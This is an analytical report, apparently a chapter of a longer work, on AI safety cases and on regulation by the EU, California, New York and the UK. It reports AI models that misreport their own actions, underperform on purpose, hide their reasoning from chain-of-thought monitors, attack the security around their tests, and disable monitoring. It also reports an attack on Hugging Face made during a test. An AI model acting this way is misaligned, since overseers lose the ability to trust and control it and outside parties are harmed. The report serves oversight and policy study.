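| It follows instructions. | Large-scale use or realistic tests | It waits for a better opportunity to disobey. |
| Monitors and people would stop it. | Testers train or imitate a hostile model and count how often monitors catch it. | It finds a method that the testers did not try. |
| It has no means of causing the harm. | Attacks on the containment, some of them by models | It hides a weakness that it has found. |

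OpenAI can no longer make the first claim about Astra's hacking. The next two depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. The last two are more robust because testers can assume the worst about the model and check whether the defences still hold. This is similar to the FDA's assumption that an attacker already controls the hospital's network.

To test the claims about behaviour, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. The model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Sol's result shows that the test can detect misbehaviour. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. With 100 tests, for example, its true rate of attempted attacks could still be about 3%. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested, especially as OpenAI had focused its training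 on respect for security restrictions.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulations are a reason for caution, because Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two results don't contradict each other, since the scenarios differ, but they suggest that good behaviour in one scenario is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, describes the most important remaining risk. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks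 unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

This weakens some of the other evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or it may have concealed its misbehaviour better. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 90. If they flagged Astra 45 times, Astra could have misbehaved 50 times with the same 90% detection rate, or 100 times with a 45% detection rate. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by planting known misbehaviour by each model among the tasks and counting how much the monitors catch.

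OpenAI answers that Astra evaded the monitors when told to, and that other tests show it is less likely than Sol to break rules of its own accord. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the safety case depend heavily on the model's good behaviour. The framework requires safeguards to withstand any ability to undermine them that OpenAI discovers in a High or Critical model. Evidence that the model probably won't use such an ability does not fully meet that requirement. Testing whether containment holds when the monitors are assumed to have failed would come closer to meeting it.

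### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. They call for a structured safety case before training begins, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account.

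The vetoes would be a large change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision. They would also put the safety case at the start of development, where Feakins and colleagues want it. But the reviewers all read the same document and work for the same company, so their judgements may fail together, as layered safeguards can.

OpenAI does not claim to have reached this standard. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines did not cover use of the models by OpenAI's staff or the public.

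Several of the recommendations would make the evidence harder for a model to corrupt. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if this passes a set limit. The systems that score a model in training should not see its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions, so investigators can rely on them after an incident.

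In November OpenAI extended its reviews beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The model has access to more systems once employees start using it, so the safety argument then depends more on its good behaviour.

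This arrangement fits the evidence better than a single decision before release, since each stage shows how the model behaves with a little more freedom. The argument still weakens at every step, because a model that behaved well without internet access may have had no chance to misbehave. OpenAI writes that it has introduced safety cases and that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, wording that does not specify which decisions the group must see.

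### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra soon after Astra, but it cancelled the release in late September. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

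In this case, test results did stop a product. The failed honesty test was also unusually reliable evidence, because it showed that the model would lie about its actions. A pass would have been weaker evidence, since the model might have told the truth only because it noticed the test. Comparing the model with the previous one also gave OpenAI a usable standard without a numerical limit on harm. That standard depends on how good the starting model is, and if each version could be slightly worse than the last, the losses would add up, as they could with updates to a medical device.

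The decision was also easier than some future ones will be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model. Astra had been released less than a month earlier, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. OpenAI has not yet stopped a model that users would love because of ambiguous signs of deception.

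### Outside assessors and common standards

OpenAI also has agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research tests models for deception, METR evaluates what models can do on their own, and Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine how models work internally. Internal examination could be especially valuable for a model like Astra because it does not rely on the model's written output. But none of these methods has yet been proven to detect lies.

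The value of the agreements depends on their terms. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI decides whether a release needs outside testing, and outside opinions are one input to the committee's advice. METR saw unpublished material and could publish its disagreement, so it was able to show that Anthropic's report on automated research was inadequate. Assessors of an OpenAI safety case would need the same access and freedom to publish, and enough time before each stage for their findings to affect the decision.

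OpenAI has also called for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit on ability. At the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

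That is a sensible place to start after Astra, but the proposed limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

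## What the law asks developers to write: the European Union, US states and the United Kingdom

Altman and Brockman's proposal did not specify what governments would do, but several have already passed laws about the risk that remains after safeguards. The European Union requires developers to judge whether that risk is acceptable, and expects developers of the most capable models to explain their judgment. California and New York require developers to publish how they manage the risk, but do not set a maximum level for it. The United Kingdom has no such law, although a parliamentary committee called for one in November 2026. In the same month, California sued OpenAI, partly over the company's public statements about its safety.

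### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used for certain purposes, including recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, or in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. *Article 9* requires the residual risk after the provider's measures to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. ISO 14971 requires the same two judgements for infusion pumps.

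Article 9 also sets the order in which developers take these measures. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants too low if they have taken time off to care for a child. The company must first eliminate or reduce this risk through design, perhaps by removing employment dates from the data. If some bias remains, it adds a control, such as having a recruiter review a sample of rejected applications. It must also give employers information about the system and, where appropriate, training.

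The design step in Article 9 must go as far as is "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost, while the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" takes cost into account. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

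The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, an employer might use the ranking software to choose whom to make redundant, which the provider did not intend but could easily predict. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets Article 9 as also requiring providers to assess the risk of malicious use. That would include applicants writing their CVs to trick the software. On that reading, the provider can't dismiss deliberate attacks as abnormal use, but Article 9 doesn't explain how to estimate their likelihood.

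The overall residual risk is harder to judge here than for an infusion pump. The pump's manufacturer could add up expected injuries across 40 hazards. The recruitment company has to combine unfair rejections with leaks of personal data, which have no common unit. It could report the two harms separately and explain why it finds the combination acceptable, but two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

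Article 9 does not define "acceptable", and for most uses on the high-risk list the provider checks its own compliance. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses the role of harmonised standards and the need for further official guidance. Companies that follow these technical standards are presumed to comply with the law. Without further guidance, a regulator could more easily show that a company had failed to judge whether a risk was acceptable than that it had judged badly.

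The public may see little of this reasoning. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to tell users about the residual risks. The final Article 9 omits that requirement, although another article requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could lead to risks.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 also gave companies more time to prepare. They moved the deadline for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, few Article 9 documents will have been legally required.

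### The Model Report

The AI assistant with its blocking classifier would usually fall under a different part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary; Meta declined, and xAI signed only this chapter.

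A developer that signs must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. Of the documents these laws call for, this is the closest to a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the safety margins it used. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. If it can't find a risk acceptable, it must not proceed with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk enough.

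For the assistant, the central part of a Model Report might look like this, with the invented figures from the discussion of the UK AI Security Institute's example:

```
Risk             Help for novices with the dangerous task
Estimate         10 expected deaths a year with safeguards on
Limit            15 expected deaths a year
Justification    Red-team testers needed about 8 weeks of evasion
                 to get help throughout a 20-week attempt
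No longer holds  A universal jailbreak works for more than a week
if               Testers need less than 5 weeks of evasion
                 The classifier is off for any group of users
                 The model gets laboratory tools
Decided by       Chief executive, after reading an outside review
```

The entry about the classifier being off would have applied to Anthropic's contractor platforms from the first day. Writing it down would have given somebody a reason to check every platform before release, though the entry alone would not have revealed the fault.

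The code requires the safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests underestimated it, and that attackers get around the safeguards. It does not specify how large the margin should be. In the example, the estimate is 10 and the limit is 15, so doubling any one of the inputs that are multiplied together would raise the estimate to 20 and exceed the limit. To stay within the limit after one such error, the original estimate would have to be 7.5 or less, and after two, 3.75 or less.

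The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions coming true
- further training, new tools or more computing power that changes what the model can do
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
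- new evidence that the tests were inaccurate

If the developer causes the change itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. This is better than a fixed expiry date alone, because a jailbreak can undermine a justification overnight. However, the developer still decides whether the damage is "material" and has a commercial incentive to decide that it isn't.

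The code also makes it harder to present only favourable results. Developers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what a score means in practice. Officials can use these samples to spot a test that was too easy or a grader that made obvious mistakes, but not to detect that the developer left out an entire test. Developers must also use qualified independent evaluators unless they search and find nobody suitable, or the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed.

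The public sees much less of this information than the AI Office does. A developer must publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Confidentiality can make developers more candid, because they can tell the AI Office how a safeguard fails without also telling attackers. But outsiders then depend on the office's staff to notice weak arguments, which the official readers of the Nimrod's safety case failed to do.

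Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the FDA with drugs, the Commission doesn't approve models before release. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days after release if it sends a shorter one on time. A recall would have little effect on copies people have already downloaded.

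### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer has to describe its own thresholds and reasons for thinking its safeguards adequate, but it doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

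The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, has studied how the state should carry out the law. Its paper, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Later legislators are supposed to learn from the disclosures which stricter rules would help.

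This works only if the state can do the checking. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider several basic questions unresolved, such as how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports officials should deal with first. Detail matters because officials can check almost nothing if a developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, whereas the public can see a developer miss a commitment to fix universal jailbreaks within a week.

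The later jobs of the study's contributors also show how few people have this expertise. One author has moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser, now works at OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the study, but a state that wants independent reviewers will be recruiting from the same small group as the companies.

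SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires reports within 15 days of incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. No injuries have been linked to the attack, so it would probably count only under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the attack meets that test is arguable. Pump manufacturers, by contrast, must report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was hurt.

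Ziosi and colleagues name New York and Illinois as states where SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. Illinois' measure is SB 315, and New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's. The table compares the two state laws with the EU's code.

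| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A summary of the Model Report, where necessary | The framework, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model | Information about the developer's safety framework |
| What the government receives | The full Model Report and its updates | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
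| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer describes any it used. | The law does not make the developer hire an auditor. |
| Who can stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. | No agency can veto a release. | No agency can veto a release. |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

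SB 53 has an advantage over the Model Report because it requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, whereas a full Model Report isn't due until the model goes on the market. Models can carry out attacks before release, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face during a test.

Neither state law gives an outside auditor a right to see any specific material. OpenAI has voluntarily gone further in its agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An auditor who saw only a company's published framework could confirm that it existed, but would need the kind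 of access OpenAI has offered to find out whether a classifier was running on every platform. Under the two state laws, a developer could refuse that access.

### The Commons committee's proposal

Britain may first need to settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must make this decision. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, the first of which is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds have not been defined.

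The committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence. The committee published its report five weeks later.

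Developers assured a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The assurance is therefore weak, because it doesn't hold the companies to a common standard.

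Under the committee's proposals, the AI Security Institute would provide technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would also have to submit a safety assessment for independent scrutiny before release. A material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

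This would move the choice of T, the limit in the AI Security Institute's example safety case, from the developer to an elected government. The risk would be no easier to measure, but a minister who set T at 15 expected deaths a year would have to defend that number to the people at risk, which a company does not have to do.

The regulator could require independent verification, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. No authority has these powers under SB 53. The scheme resembles the approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell examined, and their objection that nobody may be able to list or quantify all the harms also applies here. But the power to pause training would address their concern about models that are dangerous before release.

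The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that a developer can't reverse, such as downloadable models. The UK has limited reach here because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

The government would normally have two months to reply, so a formal response would be due in January 2027. It was cautious in April 2026, when a member of parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before developers build AI with dangerous offensive abilities. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That approach suits a recruitment tool, whose harm depends on the employer using it, but works badly for a model that breaks out of its developer's own test environment. In September the Joint Committee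 on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the present law for letting powerful developers pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved closer to the committee on 30 November, when he told a group of senior MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the government also wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. For now, though, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them optional help from the institute with independent evaluations.

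In a letter Burnham had just received, the institute said it had found no reliable evidence that existing methods are sufficient to oversee and control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites Politico. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes passages in which the institute also stresses how uncertain it is about the pace of progress. If the institute is right about the methods, a law that required a convincing safety case before release might block some future models, because their developers could not yet write one. That is the correct result under the definition of a safety case, but it would also put heavy pressure on the regulator to accept a weaker argument.

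### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

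According to reports, the complaint rests on two general laws that long predate SB 53. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's health or safety. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A judge could therefore impose safeguards that SB 53 does not require, and the amount at stake could be far larger than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

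California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A good residual-risk statement should include such limitations, but in a lawsuit they can help to show that the company knew about the danger.

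But the complaint also treats OpenAI's public assurances about its testing as deceptive. The attorney general's office says OpenAI told the public that its experimental tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) likewise lists misleading statements to consumers and the public among the alleged violations.

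A developer's lawyer might compare four ways of describing the same safeguard before anything goes wrong. The statements here are invented.

| What the developer publishes | How an opponent could use it after an incident |
|---|---|
| "Our monitors miss about one escape attempt in ten." | The company knew and went ahead anyway. |
| "Our monitors stop every escape attempt." | The company deceived the public. |
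| "We have robust monitoring and keep improving it." | It is hard to use, because it is hard to prove false. |
| Nothing | It is hard to use, unless a law required a statement. |

The first statement is the most useful to a reader and one of the two riskiest for the company. Liability alone therefore seems likely to lead companies to write vague statements rather than honest or false ones. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is already the kind of vague wording a cautious lawyer would look for.

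Drug companies face a different incentive, because a manufacturer that warns doctors about a known side effect can often use the warning as a defence. The warning gave doctors and patients the chance to decide whether to accept the risk. A warning protects an AI developer less when the victim is a third party. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so a warning in an OpenAI report would not have let it avoid the harm.

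The law can make candour less risky for developers by specifying what the document must contain. If a developer must state when its justification would stop holding, it can't omit the answer, and a vague one gives the regulator a reason to ask again. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception protects an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't stop an opponent from using the estimate in a claim under another law as evidence of what the developer knew, as Bonta is doing with OpenAI's research.

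Once an investigation begins, a developer that discloses little may have that held against it. The complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes from CyberScoop, describes OpenAI's replies to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The attorney general's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

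It is too early to tell how the suit will affect other developers. OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors in the same week, but it linked them to a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so the suit may have had little influence on them. The next round of safeguards reports from OpenAI and its competitors will be better evidence. If they contain fewer miss rates, fewer named weaknesses and more redactions than those from before November 2026, fear of being quoted in court is probably one reason.
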